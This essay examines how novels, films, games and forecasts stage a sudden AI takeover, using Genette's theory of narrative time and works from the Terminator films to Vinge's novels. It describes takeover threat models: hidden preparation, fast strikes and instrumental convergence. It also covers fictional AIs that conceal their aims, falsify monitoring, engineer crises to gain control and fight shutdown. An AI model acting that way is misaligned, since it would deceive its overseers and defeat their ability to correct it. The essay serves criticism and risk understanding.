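# How fiction stages a sudden AI takeover

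## Why a sudden takeover is hard to stage

In an AI takeover, one or more artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world, and humans cannot take it back. Writers imagined something like this long before modern computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that bans machines for fear that they will replace humanity. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the origin of the word "robot", artificial workers wipe out the human race. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) traces the fear from these works to the Terminator films. The best-known screen versions show a war in which people resist, lose ground, regroup and often win.

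Some of the researchers who worry most about advanced AI expect that a takeover would be over almost as soon as it began, with no war, and that people could not beat the AI and might not even notice it. This leaves a storyteller very little to show, and the novelists, film-makers, game designers and forecasters who have tried to portray such a takeover have all had to work around that problem.

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI. The NZ Herald's *Artificial intelligence* recounts that a director asked him to consult on a movie and complained of too much doom and gloom. In the same interview, Russell said that if machines really were more intelligent than people, and people had given them disastrous objectives, humans would have as much power as a chess player has against the best chess programs.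 In his 2021 Reith Lectures, a series of talks for the BBC, he called the result of giving a superintelligent machine the wrong objective "a conflict that we are bound to lose", as Prospect reports. Plenty of successful films end badly, but a match between a club player and a chess engine is harder to film because nobody doubts the result and the loser often cannot tell which move lost the game.

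Russell's account also lacks the usual villain. He argues that the danger comes from competence, because a very capable system with a fixed objective could use any means to achieve it. He considers consciousness a red herring, though science fiction has often supposed that machines will turn on people once they become conscious. The system he describes is hard to stage because it has no grudge for an actor to play, and a hero can't bring about a change of heart in it.

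### Takeoff, preparation and strike

Superintelligence means an AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion". People who call a takeover "fast" may be referring to any of three different periods.

- **Takeoff** is the growth of AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence.
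- **Preparation** is the period in which the AI gathers means and hides its aims before it acts openly.
- **The strike** is the open act by which the AI takes control.

A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, while a slow one would take years. Those who think a fast takeoff is possible point to AlphaZero, a program that played the board game Go against itself for about a day and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. Russell expects at least the approach to human-level AI to be gradual. He said in an interview for a World Economic Forum podcast that human-level AI would not arrive on a single day, and that each advance toward it would widen the range of tasks machines can do.

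An AI preparing a takeover has a reason to hurry if it fears a shutdown or a rival AI in another laboratory. If it feels safe, it has a reason to wait, because every extra week of hidden work can improve its odds. People around it see no difference, since nothing seems to happen in either case. The length of the strike depends on what the AI has in place when it begins. The strike could be instant if everything is ready, but it might last years if the AI still has to seize its factories and power stations.

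These speeds can occur in any combination. AI could take ten years to grow from human level to superintelligence, hide for six months and then strike in one second. It could also become superintelligent overnight but immediately enter a long war because it had no machinery. A takeover might not even involve a strike. In the same interview, Russell recommended E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), which he reads as a warning about people who hand the management of their civilisation to machines and then lose the incentive to understand it. On that reading, control passes to the machines gradually, so the takeover has no single date.

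The extreme case of a fast strike comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligence could destroy humanity. *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting this, gives a lower bound on how bad defeat could be: everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". He imagined microscopic machines that multiply, spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bodies and act on a timer.

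The single second in this scenario covers only the strike. Before it, the AI has to design the machines, persuade or pay someone who doesn't know what the work is for to help make the first ones, and wait while the rest multiply and spread. Yudkowsky gives no figure for how long this takes. So even the most abrupt takeover in the literature requires preparation time and the help of at least one person.

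A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, objects that if everyone dropped dead in a society like the present one, the AI would probably doom itself too. Yudkowsky's scenario rests on the premise that a sufficiently capable AI could first make itself independent of human infrastructure. If the objection holds, an AI would have to keep people alive or prepare for much longer in order to survive, and either would give a storyteller more material. How sudden a real takeover would be remains in dispute, but any portrayal of a sudden one faces the same problem of form.

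### What the middle of a story is made of

Screenwriters commonly plan a film in three acts. The American teacher Syd Field set out the best-known version in his handbook *Screenplay* (1979). He counted a page of script as about a minute of screen time, and divided a two-hour film into a set-up of roughly thirty pages, a confrontation of sixty and a resolution of thirty. The set-up introduces a main character who wants something and ends with a turn of events that sends the character after it. In the second act, the confrontation, the character meets one obstacle after another. Another turn, around page ninety, leads into the resolution. The film historian Kristin Thompson instead finds four parts of roughly equal length in most Hollywood features, but her two middle parts still add up to half the film, and the hero spends them in difficulties.

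A middle of this kind takes time, because the hero has to try something, fail, learn from the failure and try something else, and the audience has to follow each attempt. The outcome also has to be uncertain. An obstacle is interesting because the character might get past it, and if nobody could, the scenes spent on it only delay the ending. Finally, the story needs a witness who sees what is happening and understands at least part of it, because an audience usually learns what the threat is by watching a character find out.

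A takeover that is fast, decisive and hidden leaves a story without time, a contest or a witness. If the AI strikes within one second, the characters have no time for a first attempt, let alone a better second one. If it is as far ahead as Russell's chess program, an attentive viewer will attribute any human victory to the scriptwriter. And if it hides its preparation well, no one in the story notices or has any reason to behave differently on the last day than on the day before.

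A story can work without an open contest, as Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) does. Its characters wait in Australia for the fallout from a nuclear war that has already wiped out the northern hemisphere, and nothing they do will save them. The book holds its readers with the smaller question of how each person will spend the remaining months. That works because the characters know months in advance what is coming.

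A film about an AI could create suspense by letting viewers watch a preparation that the characters cannot see. Alfred Hitchcock told François Truffaut that a bomb going off under a table without warning gives the audience fifteen seconds of surprise, but showing them the bomb beforehand turns the same dull conversation at the table into fifteen minutes of suspense. That suspense depends on viewers hoping that somebody will look under the table. If nobody could find the bomb, or defuse it after finding it, viewers lose that hope and the scene loses its suspense.

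The simplest way to stage a sudden takeover is to make the AI less capable. The writer gives it a weakness the hero can exploit, such as a moment of overconfidence or a single off switch. The story then has time to unfold, a contest, and someone to witness it. But the antagonist no longer behaves like a superintelligence, even if the script calls it one.

### Story time and telling time

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette supplied the usual vocabulary for the problem of time in *Discours du récit* (1972, translated as *Narrative Discourse*). He compared story time, which is how long events last for the characters, with how much of the work the author spends on them. English translations call the second quantity narrative time, but "telling time" is easier to remember. In a film, telling time is minutes on the screen. People read novels at different speeds, so Genette measured a novel's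 telling time in lines and pages.

The ratio of the two gives the speed of the telling. Write S for story time and T for telling time:

- In a **scene**, T equals S, at least roughly. A conversation that an author reports word for word is the standard example.
- In a **summary**, T is shorter than S. Two years at sea go by in a paragraph.
- In an **omission**, which Genette called an ellipsis, T is zero. One chapter ends in spring and the next begins in autumn.
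- In **stretching**, T is longer than S, as in slow motion.

Genette's own list of four basic speeds included the descriptive pause instead of stretching. In a descriptive pause, the story stops while the narrator describes something. Genette saw that a slow-motion scene was possible, but thought that the long scenes in real novels were mostly ordinary scenes interspersed with description and reflection. The American critic Seymour Chatman added "stretch" as a separate speed in 1978.

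Some arithmetic shows what this means for a takeover. A film of 110 minutes, on Field's proportions, has a second act of about 55 minutes, or 3,300 seconds. To fill that act with a strike that lasts one second, the director would have to stretch the strike 3,300 times. Longer strikes are easier:

| Length of the strike in the story | What a 55-minute second act does to it |
|---|---|
| One second | Stretches it 3,300 times |
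| One minute | Stretches it 55 times |
| One hour | Runs at close to real time |
| One day | Compresses it about 26 times |
| Thirty days | Compresses it about 785 times |
| One year | Compresses it about 9,600 times |

A camera would have to shoot about 79,000 frames a second to produce the slow motion in the top row at normal projection speed. The greater difficulty is that no one can do anything in a second that would count as a struggle, and slowing the picture down does not give the heroine more to do. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something they see, so almost fourteen minutes of film would pass before she began to flinch. A spoken syllable lasts about a fifth of a second, or eleven minutes of film, so she would have time to say about three in the rest of the act.

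Compressing a long period is easier than stretching a short one, because the writer can leave out most of the material instead of having to find more. Audiences readily accept a film that covers a year, even though the factor for a year in the table is larger than the factor for a second. Readers also accept the changes of speed in Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, Genette's main example, which by his rough estimate range from a page for a minute to a page for a century.

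Writers who stretch a moment a long way tend to do it inside a character's mind. In Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Secret Miracle" (1943), a condemned playwright stands before a firing squad, and God stops the world for a year between the order to fire and the bullets' arrival. The playwright uses the year to finish his play in his head. The method suits a story about AI, where it needs no miracle. If a machine thinks 3,300 times as fast as a person, one second of the strike gives it 55 minutes of thought. The strike may therefore have room for a full second act, with the AI as its protagonist.

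A writer can only stretch or skip an event that lasts one second, and stretching it gives the human characters nothing to do. A writer can compress an event that lasts months in the usual way, which draws writers away from the strike and towards the periods before and after it. Six months of hidden preparation would fill the same 55 minutes at a compression of about 4,800 times, which is routine for a screenwriter, and the aftermath lasts years.

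### Ways round the problem

Writers have tried several devices, and each solves the problem by changing something. The change can leave the audience with a false impression, or "distortion," of how a real takeover would go.

The Terminator films and Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) tell the takeover through its survivors. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge skipped the event in one novel and slowed it down in another. Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" and the browser game *Universal Paperclips* put the reader or player on the faster side, where a human moment is long enough to act in. A short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen compresses the whole takeover into a short span that the reader follows by the clock. The short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is set before the takeover and follows television writers trying to work out how such a plot could go. *Mission: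 Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) announces the strike in advance and has the heroes race a countdown to it. Two published scenarios, the story of an AI called Sable and the forecast *AI 2027*, give the plot a middle because the AI has months of work to do before it can win.

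## The Terminator films and Robopocalypse, where survivors tell the story

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), an AI tries to exterminate humanity, but the takeover happens off screen, and the audience learns about it from a soldier who grew up in its ruins. This is survivor framing, or telling the story of a takeover through people who are still alive after it. Cameron used it again in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), and Daniel H. Wilson's novel *Robopocalypse* (2011) uses it throughout. Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) instead follows its heroes through the last day before the takeover, and they become survivors only in the closing minutes.

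### How the first two films describe the takeover

In *The Terminator*, two figures arrive in Los Angeles in 1984 from the year 2029. One is a Terminator, a machine with a metal skeleton under living human tissue. Skynet, a computer that once ran the defences of the United States, has sent it to kill a young waitress called Sarah Connor. The other is Kyle Reese, a human soldier who has come to protect her. Sarah doesn't know why anyone would want her dead until Reese explains it in a stolen car. In Cameron's *Terminator* (1983), the fourth draft of the script, the pair lie below the dashboard in a hospital car park, and Reese has to whisper while a police spotlight passes over the seats and a helicopter circles. The police or the Terminator may find them at any moment, and Cameron uses this tension to hold the audience's attention through a long explanation.

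Reese tells Sarah that there was a nuclear war, that nobody knew who started it, and that the machines did. He describes the takeover in fewer than fifty words. The military connected a powerful new computer to everything and trusted it to run the defences. The computer "got smart", came to see all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond", choosing extermination. Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes* gives this line from the finished film, and Cameron's draft has it almost word for word.

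Reese says Skynet made its decision in a microsecond, but he doesn't say how long the attack took. Cameron conveys the decision through dialogue. In real time it would last a tiny fraction of one frame, since a cinema projector shows each frame for about 42,000 microseconds.

Reese's account is also second-hand. He says "they say" because he was born after the war. What he saw for himself was the aftermath, with patrol machines called Hunter-Killers and camps where the machines disposed of people in an orderly way. He shows Sarah a number that a laser burned into his arm. (Vernor Vinge went further and wrote a novel about survivors who missed the event altogether.)

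*Terminator 2* gives a more detailed account, with dates. It comes from another Terminator, which the human resistance has captured, reprogrammed and sent back to protect Sarah's son John. Skluug, a pseudonymous contributor, quotes the speech in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI write. After a funding bill passes, Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and takes over strategic defence decisions from humans. It learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and Skynet fights back. When John asks why Skynet would fire missiles at Russia, the Terminator answers that Skynet knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

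Skynet therefore becomes self-aware 25 days after it is switched on. The famous clock time refers to that moment, and the speech gives no time for the first launch. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, so the nuclear exchange would probably be over within hours. Skynet can strike so soon because people have already built the missiles, aimed them and put a computer in charge.

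Cameron skips the takeover at the start of *Terminator 2*. Musings of Middle-Aged Geek's *Rejudging "Terminator 2"* (2021) describes how a sunny view of Los Angeles in the early 1990s abruptly gives way to the nuclear winter of 2029. In Genette's terms, this is an omission of more than thirty years. Sarah then explains in voiceover that three billion people died on August 29, 1997, and that the survivors went on to face a war against the machines, a passage quoted in Garden of Memory's *Judgment Day the Apocalypse That Never Was and What It Means Today* (2025). The world had about 5.9 billion people in 1997, so roughly half survived the day.

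The film shows the strike once, in a nightmare. Sarah stands at a playground fence and screams a warning at mothers and children who cannot hear her. She can only watch as a nuclear blast burns them all.

### How time travel supplies a struggle

According to the opening caption of *The Terminator*, the war between people and machines has lasted for decades, but the final battle will be fought in the present, tonight. It can happen in the present because Skynet has already lost the war in the future. In Cameron's draft, Reese tells a police psychologist that the resistance had smashed Skynet's defences and captured its mainframes. Killing the resistance's leader, John Connor, would have made no difference by then, so Skynet sent a Terminator back to kill his mother before he was born. This reduces a war over the whole planet to a chase through Los Angeles, with two people running from the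 Terminator.

Time travel gives the story the time, the contest and the witness that a sudden takeover lacks. The hunt lasts a few nights, long enough for Sarah to disbelieve Reese, run, get caught, learn and finally crush the Terminator in a factory press. The result is uncertain because the machine has only one body and Reese has a shotgun. When Sarah asks him in the draft whether he can stop it, he answers "Maybe" and then "I don't know". Reese is also a witness who understands the danger long before anyone else could, like a guest at Hitchcock's dinner party who arrives knowing about the bomb under the table.

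In *Terminator 2* the heroes try to prevent the takeover. Skynet sends a more advanced, shape-shifting Terminator, the T-1000, to kill John as a boy in 1995. The reprogrammed Terminator tells Sarah that an engineer called Miles Dyson is developing the microprocessor that will lead to Skynet. Dyson has been working from the damaged chip and arm of the first Terminator, which his company kept. Sarah sets out to kill him but cannot do it, and he agrees to help destroy his own research. According to The Script Lab, the raid on his laboratory ends an hour and 52 minutes into the film. Sarah lowers the reprogrammed Terminator into molten steel 21 minutes later, so that nobody can copy its chip either. Much of the film between those two scenes deals with the T-1000.

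The part of the plot about the takeover is therefore a burglary two years before the strike. It works because a visitor from the future has told the burglars the date of the strike and the engineer's name, and because all the dangerous research is in one building. People trying to prevent a real takeover would have no such visitor, and a second laboratory might be doing the same work.

### Terminator 3, which ends as the takeover begins

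At the start of *Terminator 3*, that raid seems to have worked. August 1997 has passed without a war, and Sarah has died of leukaemia. John, now in his twenties, lives without an address or a telephone in case Skynet is still looking for him. Skynet sends a new machine, the T-X, to kill his future lieutenants, among them a vet called Kate Brewster. The resistance sends another reprogrammed Terminator to protect John and Kate. The Terminator tells John that the raid only delayed the war and that Skynet will attack that day. It plans to drive the pair to Mexico, away from the fallout.

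John and Kate refuse to accept this and spend most of the film trying to stop the attack. They first try to reach Kate's father, an Air Force general in charge of Skynet, before he switches it on. A virus is spreading through the world's computers, and the general's superiors want him to use Skynet against it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3 Rise of the Machines*, Skynet started the virus to trick the military into giving it autonomy. John and Kate arrive just too late. The dying general then directs them to Crystal Peak, a bunker inside a mountain, where John believes they can destroy Skynet's central computer. They fight off the T-X on the way, and the Terminator sacrifices itself to get them through the door.

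Inside, John and Kate find a decades-old fallout shelter for government leaders, unconnected to any modern network. Skynet is software running on machines all over the world, with no central computer for them to blow up. Kate realises that her father sent them there to keep them alive. The missiles launch at 6:18 p.m., as the Terminator had predicted. Frightened voices come over the bunker's radio asking who is in charge, and John answers them.

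This ending changes the meaning of the chase. Until then, John and Kate seem to be racing to prevent a catastrophe, and every fight with the T-X seems to delay them. In the Space.com article *'Terminator 3'*, Richard Edwards calls the rest of the film little more than a retread but admires the twist. He points out that the journey to Crystal Peak was always about surviving the attack, and that the Terminator knew this from the start. It had told John that the war was inevitable, and John had chosen not to believe it. On a second viewing, the fights decide only whether John and Kate reach a shelter in time, and the detours they insist on take them further from safety.

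The film combines a takeover that its heroes cannot stop with a conventional second act by having them believe, falsely, that they can stop it. The audience shares their hope until the last few minutes, when the film no longer needs a contest and reveals the truth. A false belief like this would suit almost any story about a hidden takeover, since the characters would also think they still had time. But it depends on surprise, and a sequel cannot easily repeat it. Edwards notes that the later Terminator films never properly dealt with it.

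*Terminator 3* is also the only one of the three films in which Skynet prepares in secret. In the second film it reacts to an attempt to switch it off, but in the third it creates a problem, waits for people to ask for its help and receives control from a general who thinks he is defending his country. People in the film see the virus but don't recognize it as part of this preparation. The open attack takes up only the closing minutes, and John, by then a survivor himself, narrates the last part in voice-over.

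### Robopocalypse and its archive

Wilson, who has a doctorate in robotics, opens *Robopocalypse* twenty minutes after the end of the war. Cormac Wallace, a soldier in the human army, is in Alaska, where an AI called Archos made its last stand. In the frozen ground, his squad finds a black cube where Archos stored a history of the war, centred on the people it regarded as heroes. Wallace transcribes the recordings, and these transcriptions make up most of the novel.

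The reader therefore knows from the first page that humanity has won. Wallace also adds a note to each chapter explaining who the person is and why the episode mattered, and the notes sometimes reveal later events. Max Brooks's *World War Z* (2006), an oral history of a war against zombies, gives away its ending in the same way. Wilson's readers can still wonder who will live and how anyone could beat Archos, and not all the heroes in the archive survive.

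Much of the archive comes from security cameras, telephone calls and official interviews, which the machines collected. Survivors could describe the day their cars and household robots attacked them, but not the preparations, which they never noticed. Wilson can show those preparations because Archos recorded them. In the first of the novel's five parts, "Isolated Incidents", Archos kills the scientist who made it and escapes from his laboratory. Over the following months, a domestic robot attacks the staff of a frozen yogurt shop, and a military robot turns on people in Afghanistan. The characters treat each incident as a malfunction, but the reader knows from Wallace's notes that it isn't, so the suspense is again of Hitchcock's kind.

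Survivors call the moment when machines across the world attack at once "Zero Hour", which is also the title of the book's second part. Cars run people down, lifts and aircraft become weapons, and city-dwellers who can get away flee to the countryside. The killing continues after the first strike, and the last three parts follow more than two years of war. Small groups learn how the machines move and fight, and they capture some of the walking ones and put them to use. Humanoid robots that break free of Archos's control then join the human side, and one of them destroys Archos.

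Wilson thus shows far more of the takeover than Cameron does, including both the preparation and the strike, but he makes his antagonist careless in the process. An AI that plans to attack the whole world on one day gains little by letting a kitchen robot maul a shop assistant months beforehand, and a proper investigation might uncover the plan. It would be more sensible for Archos to prepare without such incidents, but that would leave "Isolated Incidents" almost empty. Readers could come away expecting a series of smaller attacks before a real takeover, although an AI able to wait might produce none.

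### What a surviving narrator requires

Survivors can narrate only takeovers that leave someone alive, so nobody could tell the story of the extreme case that Yudkowsky described, in which everyone dies within the same second. A reader who learned about takeovers only from survivors' stories would get a skewed picture, because the ones that kill everyone would be missing.

The writer then has to explain why the AI's strike left so many people alive. Skynet wants to exterminate humanity but relies on nuclear missiles, which kill half of it and leave the other half scattered across the world. In Cameron's draft, the machines round up most of the survivors for disposal and keep some alive to load the bodies. Archos runs labour camps too. Sparing some people is defensible if the AI Impacts objection holds, since an AI would then have a reason to keep the workers it still needed. But it would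 want those workers under its control, while the plots of the films and the novel also depend on free people with weapons and somewhere to hide.

The survivors need an enemy they can fight, so the AI acts through machines with bodies. In Cameron's draft, the Terminator chases two people down an alley, and a shot through its eyes shows columns of data changing faster than any human eye could follow. It also runs faster than they do, but when Reese blows up a parked car in front of it, it has to stop at the flames. Although it thinks very fast, its legs face the same obstacles as theirs. Archos, in *Robopocalypse*, is also limited by its machines' bodies. It can coordinate machines across the planet, but its foot soldiers include small crawling robots that must reach a person's legs before they explode, and people can see them coming and shoot them.

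A body also helps a film-maker because audiences can cheer for it, as they probably wouldn't for a program running on rented servers. The Terminator has no more of a grudge than the AI that Russell describes, but it has Arnold Schwarzenegger's face and build. In 1984 the literary scholar Paul Brians went to see what was exciting young audiences. He recalls in *Nuclear Holocausts* his surprise and anger that they gleefully cheered for the Terminator, although its purpose was to end the human race.

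The greatest distortion in these stories is that people recover from the strike and win. In *The Terminator* they have won by 2029, 32 years after the date the second film gives for the attack, and in *Robopocalypse* they win in under three years. Skynet and Archos each carry out a devastating surprise attack but then lose the war, so neither completes a takeover. The attack is only a first defeat, after which people regroup, study the enemy and find a leader. A decisive takeover would leave no second chance, so anything that could affect the result would have to happen before the strike.

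### Whether AI risk is like Terminator

People who work on the dangers of AI have often objected to comparisons with these films. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in March 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*, and called its story of robots that come to loathe humanity ridiculous. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, Sam Harris dismissed spontaneously malicious machines as a cartoon fear that nobody serious held. Yudkowsky then complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about AI risk.

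The post by skluug, who quotes both conversations, defends the comparison. Skluug starts from the premises that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals, and argues that these premises make for a plausible film for the same reason they make for a real danger. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *Terminator* wants to know whether machines might exterminate humanity, not whether cyborgs will travel through time. An expert who replies that it is nothing like the film, and then describes machines exterminating humanity, will confuse the listener.

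The defence is persuasive on the AI's motive. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to take some of the same steps, such as protecting themselves and removing anyone who could interfere, even without hatred. Skynet fits this pattern in both of Cameron's films. In the first it sees people as a threat, and in the second it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn about AI and robotics* calls Skynet's behaviour "highly plausible", because a system told to defend against all attacks may have done so when its own operators moved against it. That is close to Russell's warning about competent machines with badly chosen objectives. Piper's complaint about loathing applies better to other films, such as *The Matrix* (1999), where,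 as skluug notes, an AI character gives an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague.

Another objection is that many researchers expect something slower and less like a war. Dylan Matthews made this case in a Vox article, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier.", using two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the first, people gradually lose the ability to steer a society that machines increasingly run. In the second, AI systems that seek influence end up in a position to take over when something goes wrong. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. He added that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator". Even so, it involves many systems that society has come to depend on, whereas in Cameron's story a single computer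 attacks its makers 25 days after they switch it on.

The films are harder to defend on speed. According to skluug, they depict fairly faithfully a fast takeoff, in which a single system quickly becomes capable enough to endanger everyone. That description fits the backstory of *Terminator 2*. Its 25 days are a little long, but Skynet learns at an accelerating rate, and its operators realise what is happening only when it is too late to switch it off. The strike is also fast, but the resemblance ends there, because the war continues for another 32 years and the faster side loses.

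In the post, skluug concedes much of this, describing the war as "a broadly fair fight" and observing that the machines never do anything especially clever. To skluug, the most likely explanation is that "there would be no movie if humans didn't stand a chance." On this view, a critic who finds Skynet too weak should say that AI risk is worse than *Terminator*, and has no reason to deny the likeness.

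That answer works if the comparison is meant to convey how much is at stake, but less well if it is meant to show what people could do about it. Someone who believed the first film's account of the future would have good reason to store weapons and train soldiers for a long resistance, as Sarah later does. If the strike settled the matter, those preparations would be useless, and only action beforehand could help. The defence would be stronger if it rested on *Terminator 2*. Its heroes spend most of the film fighting a machine with a body, but they act against Skynet itself in 1995, before the strike, by persuading an engineer to give up his work and helping him destroy it.

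## Two Vernor Vinge novels that skip the event or slow it down

In skluug's view, *The Terminator* gives people a fair fight because there would be no film without one. The American novelist Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) thought writers had a deeper problem, which was that they could not describe the winner at all. Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, wrote fiction about the arrival of superhuman intelligence and also seriously forecast it in "The Coming Technological Singularity", an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993.

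### The wall across the future

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the version that the *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, predicted that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than people. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Such minds would speed up progress and probably design still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge compared the change to the step from animals to humans. People can try out plans in imagination thousands of times faster than natural selection can test adaptations on living creatures. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He called this the Singularity and thought it might sweep away all human rules "in the blink of an eye".

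Vinge suggested that science fiction writers may have been the first to feel the effect. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do, and they could once set their wildest ideas millions of years in the future. Now they increasingly ran into "an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation led to something unknowable within decades. Even a story about an empire of a few planets had become difficult, because by the time anyone could build one, its builders would probably no longer be human.

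This wall would come from a mind that thinks differently from people, not just faster. To show why nobody could safely lock up a superhuman machine, Vinge asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who thought a million times more slowly. A prisoner would have a year to plan an escape in about 32 seconds of the captors' time. Vinge called this kind of mind "weakly superhuman". A novelist can write about it because it thinks like a person and only has more time. A "strongly superhuman" mind would also think in ways that people cannot. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A novelist has the same difficulty describing a strongly superhuman mind.

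Vinge expected the event to surprise even the researchers who caused it, since they might have thought they were only adjusting a few settings. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a day or a month later.

Vinge had been working on the problem for ten years when he wrote the essay. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dates his first printed piece on the Singularity to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine. Between that piece and the essay, he published two novels that deal with the problem. *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) skips the event, and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shows it and then moves to a region where minds cannot run so fast.

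### Marooned in Realtime and the missing event

The plot of *Marooned in Realtime* depends on the "bobble", an invention from Vinge's earlier novel *The Peace War* (1984). A bobble is an impenetrable mirrored sphere inside which time stands still. It bursts after a fixed period, and the person inside steps out without having aged or noticed any delay. People use bobbles as shields, weapons and storage, and, as Kirkus Reviews explained in 1986, for one-way trips into the future.

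In *Marooned in Realtime*, everyone outside a bobble, a field that stops time for whatever is inside, disappears at some point in the twenty-third century. The people inside don't see it happen. Their bobbles burst at different times over the following ages, and they find an Earth with no other people and only ambiguous clues to what happened. The main story takes place 50 million years later, when humanity numbers some 300 people, according to the Publishers Weekly review.

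In Vinge's novel the characters skip the event along with the reader, whereas the start of *Terminator 2* skips a war that people in the story have lived through. None of Vinge's survivors can explain the event to the others the way Reese explains the war.

Vinge leaves open what happened. Humanity may have passed through a Singularity into some other form of existence, or aliens may have attacked. Critics have generally preferred the first explanation. Walton (2009), in *Murder in deep time*, writes that everyone disappeared in a Singularity, and SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind like an abandoned playground. Even on that reading, an AI need not have taken control. Vinge's essay lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including some in which people become superhuman themselves through biology or close links with computers.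 The vanishing may have been an AI takeover, but the novel doesn't establish that. It is still relevant because a writer could leave out a sudden AI takeover in the same way.

Vinge builds the book around a murder. Yelén and Marta Korolev, a couple with very advanced equipment, have spent the 50 million years gathering enough survivors to restart civilisation and eventually reach a Singularity of their own. The whole settlement jumps forward in bobbles to meet one last large group. Somebody tampers with the Korolevs' computers, so the jump leaves Marta outside and lasts far longer than planned. She lives another forty years alone on Earth, and Fantasy Book Cafe's review gives the murder weapon as old age. Marta keeps a diary, which Walton calls the key to the case.

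Yelén gives the investigation to Wil Brierson, a policeman whom a criminal had sent thousands of years into the future against his will. The later arrivals believe he is a great detective because his son wrote novels that portrayed him as one. The suspects are the seven survivors with the most advanced technology, and Brierson does not rule out Yelén. He interviews each about possible motives and about what they think happened to the human race, so he is working on two locked-room mysteries at once. His assistant, Della Lu, has spent most of nine thousand years exploring the galaxy alone. She has found traces of two other civilisations that vanished in a similar way, but no proof of the cause.

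Unlike the vanishing, the murder takes forty years, the victim describes it in her own words, and the detective can catch the culprit. When the killer feels cornered, he seizes all the settlement's advanced machines at once, except Della Lu's, and attacks. Lu wins, but about half of the remaining people die. Vinge therefore does stage one sudden seizure of machines, but a human carries it out, for reasons a detective can work out.

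Reviewers disagreed about how well the substitute plot works. Publishers Weekly called the book "a bust" as a mystery, complained that most of the characters were stick figures, and found some of the sidelights more interesting. Walton never tires of the book, mainly because of Marta's diary. Neither opinion suggests that readers kept reading mainly to find out who did it.

The survivors' equipment provides some evidence of what led up to the vanishing. People who entered their bobbles later have far better equipment than those who entered earlier, and among the most advanced, even a small difference in departure dates makes a noticeable difference in their machines. Readers can use these differences to trace how technology accelerated until shortly before the vanishing.

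An author can defend leaving out an event they think is beyond description, but the omission also leaves the event without causes that anyone could have acted on. *Terminator 2* conveniently supplies an engineer, a laboratory and a date, whereas Vinge's survivors cannot name a decision that someone should have made differently. They are alive only because they were inside bobbles at the time. Readers could conclude that a takeover is like an asteroid strike, with nobody responsible. In the essay, however, Vinge argued that although competition would make the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, people could still influence how it began, even if they could not be sure how best to do so.

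### A Fire Upon the Deep and its shrinking units of time

*A Fire Upon the Deep*, which shared the 1993 Hugo Award for best novel, puts the event in its prologue. The narrator begins by doubting whether anyone can tell such a story: "Even the omniscient viewpoint quails" (Vinge, 1992).

A human civilisation called Straumli Realm has sent a team of "archaeologist programmers" to a dead planet, where an archive has lain underground for perhaps five billion years. They bring their families and expect to stay for a year or more. They try to be careful by relying on their own computers, and they hesitate to connect the site to any outside network. But they also follow the archive's instructions to build a faster local network and then add to it, after which Vinge covers the next year in five words.

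By the end of that time the network has become more than human, and the team has barely noticed. Two smaller programs, copied some weeks earlier from the researchers Sjana and Arne, hide inside it and talk about the new mind, later called the Blight. One of them says it is "barely three days old". The real Sjana and Arne suspect something and meet in an airless tunnel, where they talk by touching helmets, though the dust at their feet is probably passing on every word. They have no independent way to find out how far the takeover has gone. The Blight can falsify every camera picture and every message from home, and no supply ship has called for six months because the archive recommended this as a safety measure.

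Days pass. The adults put their children into coldsleep, a form of suspended animation, and load them onto a freighter while pretending to prepare for departure. They also refit an armed frigate. The Blight knows and tolerates this because the people are still of some use. In less than an hour it will be able to spread safely between the stars, and it experiences each hour as longer than all the time before.

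The narration slows from hours to minutes, then to seconds. The two ships take off with almost half the people aboard. As a precaution, the Blight searches the humans' oldest records in some thousandths of a second and discovers that someone loaded a data container onto the frigate a hundred hours earlier. It immediately abandons its orderly plan. The people still in the laboratory have a moment of horror at their screens. The place changes more in ten seconds than a human civilisation would in ten thousand years.

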